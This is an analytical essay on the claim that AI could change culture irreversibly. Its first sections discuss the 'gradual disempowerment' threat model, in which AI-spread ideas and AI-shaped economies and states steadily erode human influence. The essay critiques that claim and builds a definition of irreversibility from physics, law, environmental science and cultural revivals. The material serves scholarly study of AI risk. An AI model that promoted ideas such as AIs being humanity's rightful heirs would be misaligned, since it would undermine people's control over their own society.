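# What irreversibility means for AI-driven cultural change

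## The claim that AI could change culture irreversibly

Culture here means everything people learn from one another, including beliefs, practices, values, art and media. Until recently, people did nearly all the work of making culture, choosing what to keep and teaching it to the next generation. AI can now do some of this work, and a group of AI researchers has argued that if it comes to do most of it, people could permanently lose their influence over culture. Their argument is part of a wider one about *gradual disempowerment*, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in them step by step.

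The claim is that AI could change a culture in ways that people might be unable to reverse by the time many of them wanted to. Suppose that, some decades from now, AI writes most of a country's songs, stories and news, and most people there turn to AI for advice about work, marriage and how to vote. They chose this freely because the AI versions were cheap, plentiful and often better. Then a large part of the population comes to think that something has gone wrong and wants to change course, perhaps because few children learn an instrument any more, or because the advice pushes everyone towards the same few ways of living.

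Music gives a rough idea of how far off that country is. In July 2026 fully AI-generated tracks made up half of all new uploads to Deezer, a French streaming service, according to Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*. Listeners lag far behind. Close to 90,000 such tracks arrive each day and account for only 1 to 3% of listening, as 송 (2026) reported in *Deezer, 하루 9만 곡 밀려드는 AI 음악 검색서 지운다*. Deezer also plans to give users a switch that excludes AI music from their searches, which Wendel (2026) announced in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. So for now the way out is open, at least for people who know that they might want it. Many may not: 74% of streaming users believe that they have no fully AI-made music in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data put the share who do have some at 57%, according to Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*. (The first figure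 comes from a survey and the second from the company's own records, so the comparison is loose.)

### Variants and their hosts

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the argument. It is a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning that condenses a longer text of January 2025. Its treatment of culture borrows from the study of cultural evolution, which sees a culture as made up of *cultural variants* (single beliefs, practices or works that compete for adoption). People copy these variants with small changes, and the more successful versions spread without anyone having to plan it.

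Jan Kulveit, who developed the cultural part of the argument, gave a plainer version of it a year later in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (Kulveit, 2026), using the recipe for Black Forest cake as an example. Some versions of the recipe spread because they taste better, some because they use local ingredients, and some, these days, because they photograph well. Other limits are so familiar that nobody notices them. No cake recipe runs to millions of words or kills the cook, because a recipe has always had to fit into human memory and leave the people who know it alive.

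The essay's title refers to a belief that broke that last rule. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, Nongqawuse, had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise, bring better cattle and drive out the British. A cattle disease was already spreading, which made the prophecy easier to believe. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and some 40,000 people starved within a year or so. Hardly anyone holds the belief today, and Kulveit argues that this is because it ruined the community that held it. He compares this to the rule of thumb that a germ spreads badly if it kills its hosts too quickly. Ideas that harm their carriers can survive, but there has been a limit to how harmful they can get.

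The floor was low. It did nothing for the 40,000, and it leaves plenty of room for ideologies that direct their harm at outsiders, as Kulveit points out. It was also weakening before AI arrived. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that societies with bad norms used to lose out to their neighbours. He said this pressure has weakened because people are richer and so much of the world now shares one culture.

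On this argument, AI could entirely remove the limit on how harmful ideas can become to people. When a virus lives mainly in one species and only occasionally infects another, its evolution doesn't limit how deadly it is to the second. Similarly, if ideas come to spread mainly from one AI system to another, whether they are good for people will have little effect on how well they spread.

Readers of the essay objected that this proves too much. One commented under *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* that most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa minds to spread, yet more than nine million Xhosa live in South Africa today. Another asked why ideas that no longer depend on people should become harmful to them rather than neutral. The objection is fair as far as it goes, since removing a limit on harmful ideas does not by itself favor them, but Kulveit does name a pressure that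 would. He thinks mass self-destruction on the Xhosa pattern is less likely than the spread of ideas that persuade people to put resources into promoting them. While people still own most things, ideas that can do this have an advantage. Asked for concrete cases, he listed the belief that AIs are humanity's rightful heirs and should inherit its wealth, the belief that people ought to merge with AI, and a culture that gradually restricts human freedom in the name of preventing harm.

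### From helping to steering

The longer version's chapter on culture describes three ways AI affects culture. AI produces songs, stories, images and arguments, and ranking and recommendation systems determine which of these people see. People also spend hours talking to AI advisers and companions that they once spent talking to each other, and they pick up habits of thought from these conversations. Earlier technologies changed only one or two of these processes. The printing press copied books but did not write them, and television could not converse with its viewers.

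An incident in 2024 involved all three. Google's AI recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, advice that came from an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried it and wrote an article about it, which ended up in training data. AI systems were soon citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue. Kulveit describes this as an early, harmless example of a recipe that people would never have arrived at by themselves.

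The chapter next argues that AI would speed up cultural evolution, because it can produce and try out variants much faster than people can. Societies learn to live with harmful ideas and habits through taboos, mockery, schooling and law, defences that the chapter calls "antibodies". These take years or generations to form. If new variants arrive faster than that, people meet each one unprotected. This worry is plausible, but the chapter does not measure how fast variants would arrive or how fast defences form, and the same AI might help people build their defences sooner. Duvenaud calls good advice from AI the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts that it will be enough, partly because people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to act together, and partly because governments may not let citizens have AI that works wholly on their behalf.

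AI does not have to act alone for this to happen. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, expects teams of people and AI to displace unaided people first. If these teams produce work that fits human values less well, but win anyway because they are quicker, culture will shift even though people are still nominally doing the work. The people who own the systems also have their own aims. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes AI as a partly invisible cultural force that may cause whole populations to drift without recognising the source. It adds that the power to direct this force lies with the few companies and states that can afford the largest models.

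The best-known objection comes from Tom Davidson, who has written at length about gradual disempowerment. He grants that AI may make most of culture but sees no reason why people would stop being its main consumers. He argues that people will be rich and have strong instincts against dying, and that they will not pay for a culture that harms them. Duvenaud agrees that somebody will make culture for people as long as they have money. But he expects that niche to be very small beside a much larger and faster exchange of culture between machines, and he fears that the larger system could crush it. A commenter in the discussion of Kulveit's essay replies that wealth does not shield people from culture, because culture helps determine what they want in the first place. The commenter's example is the philosopher Will MacAskill, who has no superhuman powers of persuasion but whose ideas have led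 many people to give away money and change careers.

That reply seems right about the mechanism but leaves the size of the effect open. People's wants are partly learned, but there are limits to how much they can change. How far a culture can lead people to want things that threaten their own survival is an empirical question, and this debate offers only anecdotes about it. Another commenter guessed that mild versions of the threat are likely and that catastrophic ones have perhaps a 10% chance, provided that people have trustworthy AI advisers.

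### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, the human share of influence over culture shrinks, but human life, including cultural life, may go on well or even improve. In *absolute disempowerment*, people become worse off because the culture around them stops meeting their needs or harms them.

Their example of the relative kind is the position of Indigenous cultures in North America. Such a culture can flourish, with its own art, ceremonies and language, and still be marginal on a continent where other people shape the main culture. Human culture as a whole might one day be similarly marginal beside a culture made by and for machines. The comparison is uneasy because Indigenous cultures became marginal through conquest and dispossession, which were neither gradual nor painless, but it does show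 that a living culture can have little influence over what surrounds it.

Duvenaud compares this loss of power to that of the British monarchy. Parliament and the press took over the important decisions so slowly that it is hard to say when the monarch's role became ceremonial. He thinks ordinary people could lose power in a similar way while living comfortably for a long time, with cheap goods and excellent services. The harm would come later, when land or energy ran short and people had to compete for it from a weak position. Relative disempowerment is therefore dangerous mainly because it leaves people unable to prevent absolute disempowerment.

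### Where the claim of permanence comes in

Kulveit and colleagues use three expressions for a lasting loss. In the abstract of their conference paper, they warn of an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence over crucial societal systems", which would bring about a catastrophe "through the permanent disempowerment of humanity". In the introduction to the January 2025 text, they also use "permanent disempowerment", alongside "an irrecoverable loss of potential". All three phrases describe a loss of influence, power or potential, and none refers to an older culture that people could not get back.

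"Effectively" is a sensible hedge, since a change might be reversible in theory even if nobody could reverse it in practice. "Permanent" and "irrecoverable" have no such hedge, and the paper does not explain the move from the weaker claim to the stronger ones.

The chapter on culture explains how people could lose the ability to steer cultural change, but it, too, gives no separate argument that they could never regain it. A culture that evolves too fast for its defences is in serious trouble for as long as that lasts, but this does not show that the trouble would be permanent.

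The nearest thing to an argument for irreversibility, given in the general-reader summary that accompanies *Position*, concerns how the economy, culture and the state affect one another. If people try to protect their place in the economy through laws and public attitudes, companies that profit from replacing them will use their growing wealth to influence both. A state that depends on taxes from AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens, and it may have AI tools that shape their beliefs, making it harder for them to organise. Each remedy therefore depends on a system over which people are also losing influence. *Memetic Capture* (2026) places culture at the start of this process because people form the values there that guide how they govern everything else. As evidence that the process has begun, it points to the political effects of social media algorithms, but it supports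 this large and disputed claim with a single work from 2014.

This is a good reason to expect resistance to fail while disempowerment is under way, but it does not show that every later attempt would fail too. The same summary treats permanence as settled, arguing that disempowerment could plausibly lead to human extinction because it would be "global and permanent". Duvenaud is more cautious in conversation. He says it is a big open empirical question whether any arrangement stays stable at the top, and recalls that Rome grew ever more powerful until new religions and rivalries formed inside it. This offers limited comfort, because he thinks the likely alternative to a lasting world order is endless competition. Competition would not give influence back to people merely because one set of rulers fell.

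### Two readings of the claim

In the imagined country, "it is too late to go back" could mean that the old culture can't be recovered. The recordings may all survive, but the last musicians who learned by playing with older musicians are dead, and so are the audiences who knew when to join in. People who try to revive the music produce something different, though it may be good. On this reading, the country has lost a *cultural state*, meaning what a culture contains at a given time. Its people may still be able to run their own affairs, and could shut down the AI song services next year and start afresh.

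The sentence could also mean that people can no longer change the culture they have, either by restoring the old one or by creating something new. Even with complete archives and regular elections, they might not know of any alternative, or might be unable to judge it, agree on it or carry it out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing both its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of restoring it. Voting alone would not be a safeguard. As Kulveit writes, "If the Xhosa had voted, they would have voted to kill the cattle."

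A loss of this second kind would be much harder to detect than a lost song. Duvenaud told the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that claims such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" are still very vague, because testing them means defining what a group wants and working out what would have happened otherwise. This is hardest for culture, because culture shapes what people want. Kulveit expects that disempowerment will probably feel fine to the people experiencing it, since their culture will by then explain why it is good. A poll that found nearly everyone in the imagined country content would not show whether they had chosen well or could no longer choose.

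## What it means to call a change irreversible

In one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs only one way. But if the word applies to every change, it can't be used to pick out the ones worth worrying about. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) starts from this problem in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working will never get the afternoon back. Likewise, a country that listens to AI-written songs for a year and then returns to its old ones has permanently lost a year of listening to the old ones.

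Whether a change counts as irreversible depends largely on how narrowly one describes it. If the description includes the date, every change is irreversible. When a government builds a highway in May, nobody will ever use that land for anything else in that particular May, but a later government can still remove the highway. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, point out that with enough time, energy and money people could in principle undo the effects of any change, so nothing would count as irreversible. They ask for a definition that avoids both results.

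### Three senses from physics

Physicists have used the word "irreversible" since the 1850s and still mean different things by it. The philosopher of physics Uffink (2006) distinguishes three meanings in *Three Concepts of Irreversibility and Three Versions of the Second Law*.

In one sense, a process is irreversible if a theory's laws forbid the reverse process, the one you would see if you filmed the original and ran the film backwards. The reverse process doesn't have to ever happen for the original to count as reversible. For example, the sun never rises in the west, but the laws of celestial mechanics would allow it.

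Chemists and many physicists use "reversible" differently, to describe a change so slow that the system stays almost in balance throughout. Uffink (2018), in *Bluff your way in the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, compares this to moving a cup of tea filled to the brim without spilling any.

The most useful sense of irreversibility for culture comes from Max Planck, and Uffink calls it *irrecoverability*. Suppose a process takes a system from state *s* to state *s′* and its surroundings from *Z* to *Z′*. For Planck, the process is reversible if some other process can take the pair (*s′*, *Z′*) back to (*s*, *Z*), and irreversible if none can. The return can follow a different path. For example, a hiker who has walked down a mountain can return to the top by cable car. That alone does not make the descent reversible in Planck's sense, because the cable car used electricity and the surroundings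 must also return to their original state.

The freedom to take any route applies directly to culture. If a village gave up its songs over thirty years, its children could learn them from recordings or from a neighbouring village that kept singing them, without the village having to undo those thirty years step by step. The physicist Percy Bridgman, whom Uffink quotes, made the same point about engines: reversing a change means restoring the original situation, whatever the order of the steps.

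A slow change can still be irreversible. Uffink notes that an electrical condenser can discharge so slowly that it stays close to equilibrium throughout, and the discharge is still irreversible in Planck's sense. The word "gradual" in "gradual disempowerment" is therefore no evidence of whether people could undo the process.

Two parts of Planck's idea fit culture less well. First, he required complete recovery, but no culture ever returns to an earlier condition in every respect. People who revive a song know that it once died out, which the original singers did not. Taken literally, his standard would again make every cultural change irreversible. Second, "can" has several meanings, which Uffink separates into what a theory allows, what is available in the actual world and what is available to us. Planck meant the actual world, while his predecessor Kelvin was concerned with energy "available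 to man". Physicists mostly see Kelvin's version as a weakness, because a law of nature should not depend on human skill. For culture, though, the question is what people are able to do, so any useful definition has to say which people.

### Relative and terminal irreversibility

Environmental scientists apply the word to changes that people cause, which brings it closer to culture, but they seldom define it. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, screened the full text of 996 articles. Irreversibility or reversibility played a substantive part in the argument or results of 91 articles, and 74.7% of those gave no definition. Another 319 articles used the terms only in passing, and 38.1% of those included a warning. The reviewers conclude that "irreversible" has become what philosophers call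 a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, and that it sometimes serves only as an alarm. They left out research on combined social and ecological systems, so their figures don't measure how carefully people apply the word to societies.

Buhr and colleagues' most useful distinction is between relative and terminal irreversibility. A change is *relatively* irreversible if it can't be reversed on a stated scale of time or space. A glacier that melts this century might return after thousands of years, but farmers need its water now. A change is *terminal* if it can never be reversed, as with extinction. They caution, though, that some people claim to be developing technologies that could bring extinct species back. Calling a loss terminal is therefore partly a prediction about what people will never learn to do. They also list heavy water pollution as terminal, which seems wrong,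 because people have cleaned up some very dirty rivers.

The review quotes two definitions that can classify the same change differently. Both come from glossaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The fifth assessment report calls a change irreversible if recovery takes substantially longer than the damage did. The sixth compares recovery time with "the time scale of interest" instead. Suppose a lake turns foul in five years and would clear by itself in fifty. The change looks irreversible under the older definition, because recovery takes ten times as long as the damage did, but it is reversible under the newer one for anyone thinking in centuries.

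Both glossaries count only recovery through natural processes. That may suit ice sheets, but it would exclude all cultural recovery, which depends on people. The time scale is also a matter of choice. Two influential studies of climate tipping points, which the review discusses, separate a "political time horizon" of less than a hundred years from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. Rosier and colleagues, in a 2021 paper that Buhr and colleagues quote, used "permanently irreversible" for the stronger of two cases, because "irreversible" alone no longer meant that there was no way back.

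### A definition with five blanks

The economist Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree, depending on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke them, and whether anything could substitute for what has been lost.

Pols and Romijn add that a change is always irreversible *for someone*. They define a change as irreversible for a party if its effects will probably last for that party's lifetime or longer, the party has no way to undo them and cannot get one, and the change destroys something the party has reason to consider irreplaceable. Creating something, such as nuclear waste, can also qualify. Their main example is the 99-year leases that Tanzania's government granted to foreign investors, which may not be irreversible for the country but are for the smallholders who farmed the land. They call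 a change universally irreversible if all of humanity together could not reverse it, as when the last speaker of a language has died.

This comes close to what a discussion of culture needs, but it fixes the period at a lifetime and makes no separate allowance for cost. It also uses the same party for those who suffer the change and those who would have to undo it. These often differ. A minority may be unable to repeal a law that harms it, although the government could do so in a week. Separating these elements gives a definition with five blanks:

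*A change in feature F is irreversible for agents A, within time T, at cost up to K, by standard of sameness S, if nothing that A could do within T, for K or less, would bring F back to a condition that counts as the same by S.*

F is whatever has changed. A is the group that would undo the change, acting together, and T is the time counted from when they begin. K includes effort and sacrifice as well as money. S is how close the result must come to the original.

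In an imaginary village, people sang their own songs at weddings until AI-made music replaced those songs. Nobody there can sing them now. An archive holds recordings, but the parts are too intricate to pick out by ear without training. Two singing teachers in the nearest town could learn the songs and pass them on. The village can reverse the change under the settings in the middle column of the table below. Switching just one of the five settings, whichever it is, to its right-hand column version makes the change irreversible.

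| Blank | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| F, the feature | The wedding songs | The lullabies, which nobody recorded or remembers |
| A, the agents | The whole village | One family of four, when the songs need a dozen voices |
| T, the time | Twenty years | Before next summer's weddings |
| K, the cost | Two teachers' wages and an evening a week | Free evenings only, with no money for teachers |
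| S, the standard | The same words and tunes, sung from memory | Singers in an unbroken line from parent to child |

Three of these failures are relative, because they could be solved with more neighbours for the family, more years for the project with the summer deadline, and more money for the unpaid singers. The loss of the lullabies is terminal unless a forgotten tape turns up. The loss of the unbroken line is also terminal, because nothing anyone does now can undo the break.

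The definition also clarifies two loosely used words. A loss is *permanent* if no realistic route will repair it, whoever tries and however long they take. It is *recoverable* if some realistic route exists, even a slow and expensive one. A loss can therefore be irreversible for everyone now alive and still be recoverable. The two useless results from the start of the section come from extreme settings of the definition. Every change is irreversible if S requires bringing back the very same afternoon, and almost no change is irreversible if A, T and K have no limits and S is loose enough.

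### Lost flexibility and the loss of something unique

The law had to make decisions about irreversible harm long before the term was clearly defined. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to report any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve. American courts also ask whether a plaintiff faces "irreparable harm" before they order a project to stop while a case continues. In 1987 the Supreme Court refused to presume that environmental harm is always irreparable, but it observed that money can seldom make up for such harm, which is often "permanent or at least of long duration". The Court thus treated very long-lasting harm much like permanent harm.

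Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, allows a loss to be irreparable in more than one way. Perhaps nothing can restore the earlier state, or a remedy exists but is not enough, or outsiders can never know whether it is enough. The last could happen in the village, where a visiting musicologist might find the revived songs perfect even if an old woman found them lifeless.

In his 2008 essay Sunstein argues that people who worry about irreversible harm have two separate things in mind. One is *lost flexibility*. Suppose officials must choose between keeping a redwood forest and letting a company clear it, and they do not yet know how much the forest will matter to people later. Keeping it lets them change their minds as they learn more, and economists call the value of keeping that choice open option value. The other is the *loss of something unique*. When a species of tiger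 dies out, people mourn the tigers themselves as well as the lost options, and no sum of money or other animal could replace them. Sunstein accepts that unique things have finite value, since people trade them off against other goods all the time, but he argues that putting them on the same scale as money misdescribes what has been lost. He later applied both ideas to medicine and public health in *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010), where the examples include the overuse of antibiotics.

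Flexibility concerns the people who will have to choose, while uniqueness concerns the thing that has been lost. In the village, either loss can occur almost without the other. If the last lullaby disappears, something unique has gone, but the villagers can still sing whatever they like, write new lullabies or turn the AI music off. The village might instead keep every song safe in the archive but hand all decisions about its festivals to an outside company under a contract it can't break. Then nothing unique has gone, but the villagers have lost most of their say. This is close to the difference between losing an earlier state of a culture and losing the ability to change it. The match is imperfect because losing the lullaby also removes the option of singing it.

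Neither kind of loss is automatically bad or serious. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, as Sunstein remarks, but nobody proposes special precautions against it. People sometimes give up flexibility on purpose, as when they adopt a constitution that limits what later majorities can do. Preventing one irreversible loss can also cause another. If the village banned AI music for a generation, the songs its teenagers would have made with AI in those years would never exist.

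In 1989 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that the harm from an uninformed decision begins before anyone has cut down a tree. Officials who have nearly finished a project are reluctant to tear it down, even if they learn that it was a mistake. The redwood example leaves out this possibility that a change can become harder to reverse, in the sense defined here, while all the trees are still standing.

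### Whether the blanks allow any verdict

With five blanks to fill, people may seem able to reach whatever verdict they like. A campaigner against AI music could correctly find almost every change irreversible by choosing one year and a strict standard, while a company selling the music could correctly find almost none irreversible by choosing two centuries and a loose standard.

But stating the settings makes it clear that they would not be contradicting each other. Once the settings are fixed, whether the change is irreversible depends on facts such as whether the recordings exist, how long the songs take to learn and what teachers charge, not on the choice of words.

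Adding willing people to A, lengthening T, raising K or loosening S can make an irreversible change reversible, but never the reverse. So if all of humanity could not undo a change in a thousand years, a single village could not undo it in ten under the same cost limit and standard. But evidence that one community could not recover its music within a decade, on its own budget, does not show that the loss is permanent.

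The warning in "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al.) fills in two of the blanks. F is human influence over society's main systems, and A is presumably humanity. It does not give a time or a cost, or specify how much influence people would need to regain for the loss to count as undone. Without those, "effectively irreversible" could describe anything from a loss lasting fifty years to a permanent one.

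Part of the objection is right, because K and S depend on values as well as facts. Buhr and colleagues note that calling a change irreversible can amount to deciding that it is too costly to reverse, and they think citizens should have a say in which time horizons count. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) asks whether each sense of the word, from thermodynamics, medicine or economics, only describes or also evaluates. K and S do both. A government that refuses to pay for two singing teachers has helped to make the loss of the songs irreversible at that price, and it should not then report the loss as if its own decision had played no part.

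Unlike changes to lakes and glaciers, a cultural change can alter the standard by which people judge its reversal. Villagers who grew up on AI music might accept a rough imitation of the old songs that their grandparents would have laughed at. The change would then be reversible by the villagers' standard, even though no more of the old music had been recovered. Anyone who claims that a culture could be brought back therefore has to say whose standard they are using.

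## Restoring an earlier state of a culture

Suppose the children of the imaginary village learn the old wedding songs from the archive and sing them, word for word, at the next wedding. Their parents might be delighted that the songs are back. A folklorist at the wedding might think that the songs died out with the last singer and that the children have started something new. They agree about what happened but disagree about whether the songs have been restored, because a cultural state has several layers and the children have restored only some of them.

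| Layer | In the village | What people can rebuild from records |
|---|---|---|
| Records and objects | Recordings, lyric sheets, instruments | Copies of whatever survives, and nothing else |
| Skills | Holding a part, decorating a tune, leading a group | A good deal, slowly, if learners can check their results against the records |
| Living practice | Families singing at weddings, year after year | Only the instructions; people have to take the practice up again |
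| Meaning | What singers and guests take the songs to express | What earlier singers said about it, which new singers may or may not come to share |
| Unbroken descent | Every singer learned from an older singer | Nothing, since the break is a fact about the past |

Almost any combination of the layers can survive while the others are lost. For example, a museum may own the instruments for a kind of music that nobody can play, and a family may still sing songs whose words none of them understand.

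### Hebrew, revived and changed

The revival of spoken Hebrew is the best-known restoration of a living practice. By the second century AD people had stopped speaking Hebrew as a mother tongue. For more than 1,700 years afterwards, Jews used it for prayer and literature, and occasionally as a common language between communities. Enthusiasts in Palestine began to revive it in the 1880s, and a community was speaking it by the early twentieth century. It is now the first language of most Israeli Jews.

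Modern Hebrew differs from the language the revivalists wanted. In *Hybridity versus Revivability*, the linguist Zuckermann (2009) points out that nearly all of the revivalists were native Yiddish speakers who hoped to speak a pure Hebrew with Semitic grammar and pronunciation. He argues that they took most of their word forms from Hebrew but unknowingly took many of their sounds and sentence patterns from Yiddish and other European languages. For instance, the word for "ten" in older Hebrew is *éser* before "girls" but *asará* before "boys", while modern speakers, he reports, use *éser* for both.

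Anyone could find the older rule in the Bible, but speakers followed their own habits instead. Learners bring their own habits to a revived practice, so it may not match even an excellent archive.

The Hebrew revivalists had extraordinary motivation and a huge body of texts, and if they could not bring back the pure language, Zuckermann finds it hard to imagine a revival that would do better. One case is limited evidence for such a general conclusion, and he concedes that he can't show that every revived language must be a hybrid. Other linguists describe the modern language as Hebrew with heavy European influence, or even as Yiddish with a Hebrew vocabulary.

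He also thinks that the first speakers of a revived language shape it far more than later arrivals. He estimates that several hundred Russian speakers at the start had more influence than the million who came at the end of the twentieth century, and that Arabic-speaking founders from Morocco would have produced a much more Semitic language. If something similar holds for music, it matters who first revives the village's songs. Children raised on AI music might carry its timing and tuning into the old songs, and later singers would learn that version as the traditional one.

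But the habits of a revival's founders can fade. Reshef (2019), in *Historical Continuity in the Emergence of Modern Hebrew*, examined texts from the period and found that, as the language settled into a standard, speakers often gave up features that the first generation had picked up from other languages. So a revival can move closer to its model after it has begun. Reshef also warns that a modern feature may resemble an ancient one without having descended from it. Resemblance is therefore poor evidence of descent, and this applies to songs as well as grammar.

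Zuckermann and Holzman (2014) argue in *Let my people know!* that most Israeli students do not learn to understand the Hebrew Bible's language or know its contents well. They blame schools for treating biblical Hebrew as the students' own language. This diagnosis fits Zuckermann's theory neatly, and students anywhere might struggle with a text more than two thousand years old. Still, people who share their ancestors' words may overestimate how much of the meaning they share.

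### Ise and the upkeep of skill

The Ise shrine in Japan mostly avoids the problem of revival because the work never stops for long. According to the Encyclopedia of Shinto's *Shikinensengū*, a tenth-century legal code requires the main buildings to be renewed every twenty years in entirely new materials. The first rebuilding took place in 690. Craftspeople also remake 1,576 garments, furnishings and treasures. According to The Independent's *Why Japan's most sacred Shinto shrine has been rebuilt every 20 years*, the sixty-third rebuilding is under way and will end in 2033, at a cost of about $390 million. Ten carpenters' studios work at the shrine permanently, and foresters tend cypresses that will not be felled in their lifetimes.

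The Ise shrine is rebuilt every twenty years, which is often enough for someone who works on one rebuilding as a young carpenter to help direct the next. The builders keep the skill alive by using it, and they don't need the old timber for that. Ise has been rebuilt more than sixty times, and under a standard that required the original materials, each rebuilding would count as destruction.

The rebuilding cycle at Ise has been interrupted since it began in the seventh century, although admirers sometimes describe it as unbroken. The Encyclopedia of Shinto records that war stopped the ceremony after the Inner Shrine was rebuilt in 1462, and that it was not revived until 1585. Nobody who worked on the 1462 rebuilding could have taught the builders of 1585, so they must have learned some other way, perhaps from documents or from carpenters trained on other buildings. Ise is therefore partly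 a restoration, and it still draws about seven million pilgrims a year.

The shrine's meaning has changed more than its carpentry. In a talk reported in Writers in Kyoto's *Teeuwen on Ise Jingu*, the scholar Mark Teeuwen described how modern reformers put up fences, rearranged the shrines and placed Ise at the head of an ideology centred on the emperor. They recast the deity of the Outer Shrine, until then the lord of creation, as a provider of food to the sun goddess. Earlier pilgrims had come largely to enjoy themselves, and the present solemnity would have surprised them. Carpenters can reproduce a building very faithfully while priests and officials change what it stands for.

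Rebuilding does not always preserve the form either. At Izumo, another great Japanese shrine, the main sanctuary was once red because of Buddhist influence. MLIT's *Izumo Grand Shrine*, a text from Japan's ministry of transport and tourism, explains that the museum there displays five models of the thirteenth-century sanctuary, each by a different architect. The surviving evidence does not settle which is right. A community that wanted to restore that sanctuary could build any of the five, but it could not know whether it had succeeded.

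### Fragments without their sense

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre opens *After Virtue* (2007, first published in 1981) by imagining a society that loses the skill and meaning of science but keeps most of the rest. The public blames scientists for a series of environmental disasters, mobs burn laboratories and books, and a new government abolishes the teaching of science. Much later, people try to revive it from half-burnt pages. In the passage that First Things' *The Achievement of Alasdair MacIntyre* quotes, adults argue about relativity and phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning released, while knowing only scraps of either theory. Children memorise what remains of the periodic table and chant theorems of Euclid. Almost nobody realises that this is not science, and the contexts needed to make sense of it "have been lost, perhaps irretrievably".

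These people have records and a busy practice, and they may even be proud of their revival. They would pass a test of restoration based on participants' satisfaction, so a usable test has to measure what people can do with the material. Someone who understands the periodic table can use it to predict how an element will behave, which the chanting children can't.

MacIntyre is right to say "perhaps", because science is unusually easy to recover. The elements still behave as the periodic table describes, so a curious child who heated some metals could begin to work out what the columns mean. After enough generations, people might rebuild chemistry with very little help from the fragments. Songs and rituals can't be checked this way. For example, if nobody recorded why the bride's aunts fall silent in the third verse of a wedding song, no experiment will reveal the reason.

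MacIntyre means the story as an analogy for morality. He thinks modern people use words such as "good" much as the survivors use "mass", as relics of a way of thinking they no longer have. Yet he also thinks he can diagnose this from within the older Aristotelian tradition, which he knows through texts. If he is right, records can at least help later readers notice that something is missing, though that falls well short of restoring a shared moral practice.

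### When history is part of what people value

The folklorist at the wedding could make a stronger objection than one about the quality of the singing. Even if the children sang perfectly and understood every line, their songs would have a different history from the originals, and the original songs' history may be part of what made them valuable.

*Faking Nature* (Elliot, 1982) develops this argument for landscapes. A mining company wants to dig up sand dunes to extract rutile, a mineral, and promises to rebuild them afterwards. The company claims that this would make up for the full value of what it destroyed, a claim Elliot calls the "restoration thesis". He rejects the thesis even if no one could tell the new dunes from the old by inspecting them, because, he argues, a thing's origin helps determine its value.

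His examples appeal to intuitions that are hard to refute. Suppose someone promises you a Vermeer for your birthday and gives you an exact replica of one that no longer exists. You would be disappointed, and hearing that the two paintings look the same would not help. In another, you treasure a delicate carving until you learn that the carver made it from the bone of a person killed for the purpose. You then stop valuing it as you did, although the object has not changed.

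By this argument, nobody can ever fully restore the village's songs, because whatever people valued in the unbroken line of singers is permanently lost. This is an example of what Sunstein calls the loss of something unique.

Elliot claims only that his argument gives an extra reason to protect natural areas, one that other considerations may outweigh. He also thinks restored places have real worth. As a tactic, he advises environmentalists to argue first that restoration projects don't work, since that objection persuades people who do not share his view of value.

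His account only partly applies to culture. He values wilderness because people did not make it, but people made all of culture, so only his more general claim about origins carries over. Andrew Light, another environmental philosopher, also objects to the comparison with art forgery. In *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, Light (1998) distinguishes malicious restoration, where the promise to restore serves to excuse the destruction, from efforts to repair harm that has already happened. An AI company that tells a village it can safely stop singing because everything is in the archive is making the mining company's argument, whereas a village that turns to the archive after its singers have died is trying to repair a loss and is not deceiving anyone.

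### Why perfect restoration is too strict a test

If restoration requires the same history, every cultural change is irreversible, as it was under Planck's demand for complete recovery. Elliot's argument would then apply as much to the printing press, the radio and an ordinary change of fashion as to AI, because they would all have destroyed cultural states forever.

*History, Value, and Irreplaceability* (Matthes, 2013) describes a more general form of this problem, which it calls the proliferation problem. Everything has its own history. If that alone made a thing irreplaceable, a stolen umbrella would be irreplaceable too, yet most people are happy with a new one. Philosophers had often assumed that things valued for their history must be irreplaceable. *The Concept of the Irreplaceable* (Martin, 1979), for example, argued that utilitarianism can explain most appeals to irreplaceability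 but not those that rest on an object's history or origin.

Matthes denies that the two ideas necessarily go together. On his definition, a thing is meaningfully irreplaceable if and only if every candidate substitute would fail to be valuable *in the same way*. Applying this definition therefore requires first saying in what way the thing is valuable. Suppose you value a guitar because Jimi Hendrix played it. Any other guitar he played could then replace it, although each has a separate history. If you value it as the guitar he played at Woodstock, and he played only one there, nothing can replace it. Similarly, several heirlooms may matter to a family only because they belonged to a great-grandmother, in which case one could replace another.

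The definition covers practices as well as physical objects. If the villagers value the wedding songs as the songs their great-grandparents sang, children who learn them from the archive have the same songs. But if the villagers value them as something each singer received in person from an older singer, the revived songs can't replace what was lost. The villagers might reasonably care about both, in which case the archive restores only part of what they valued.

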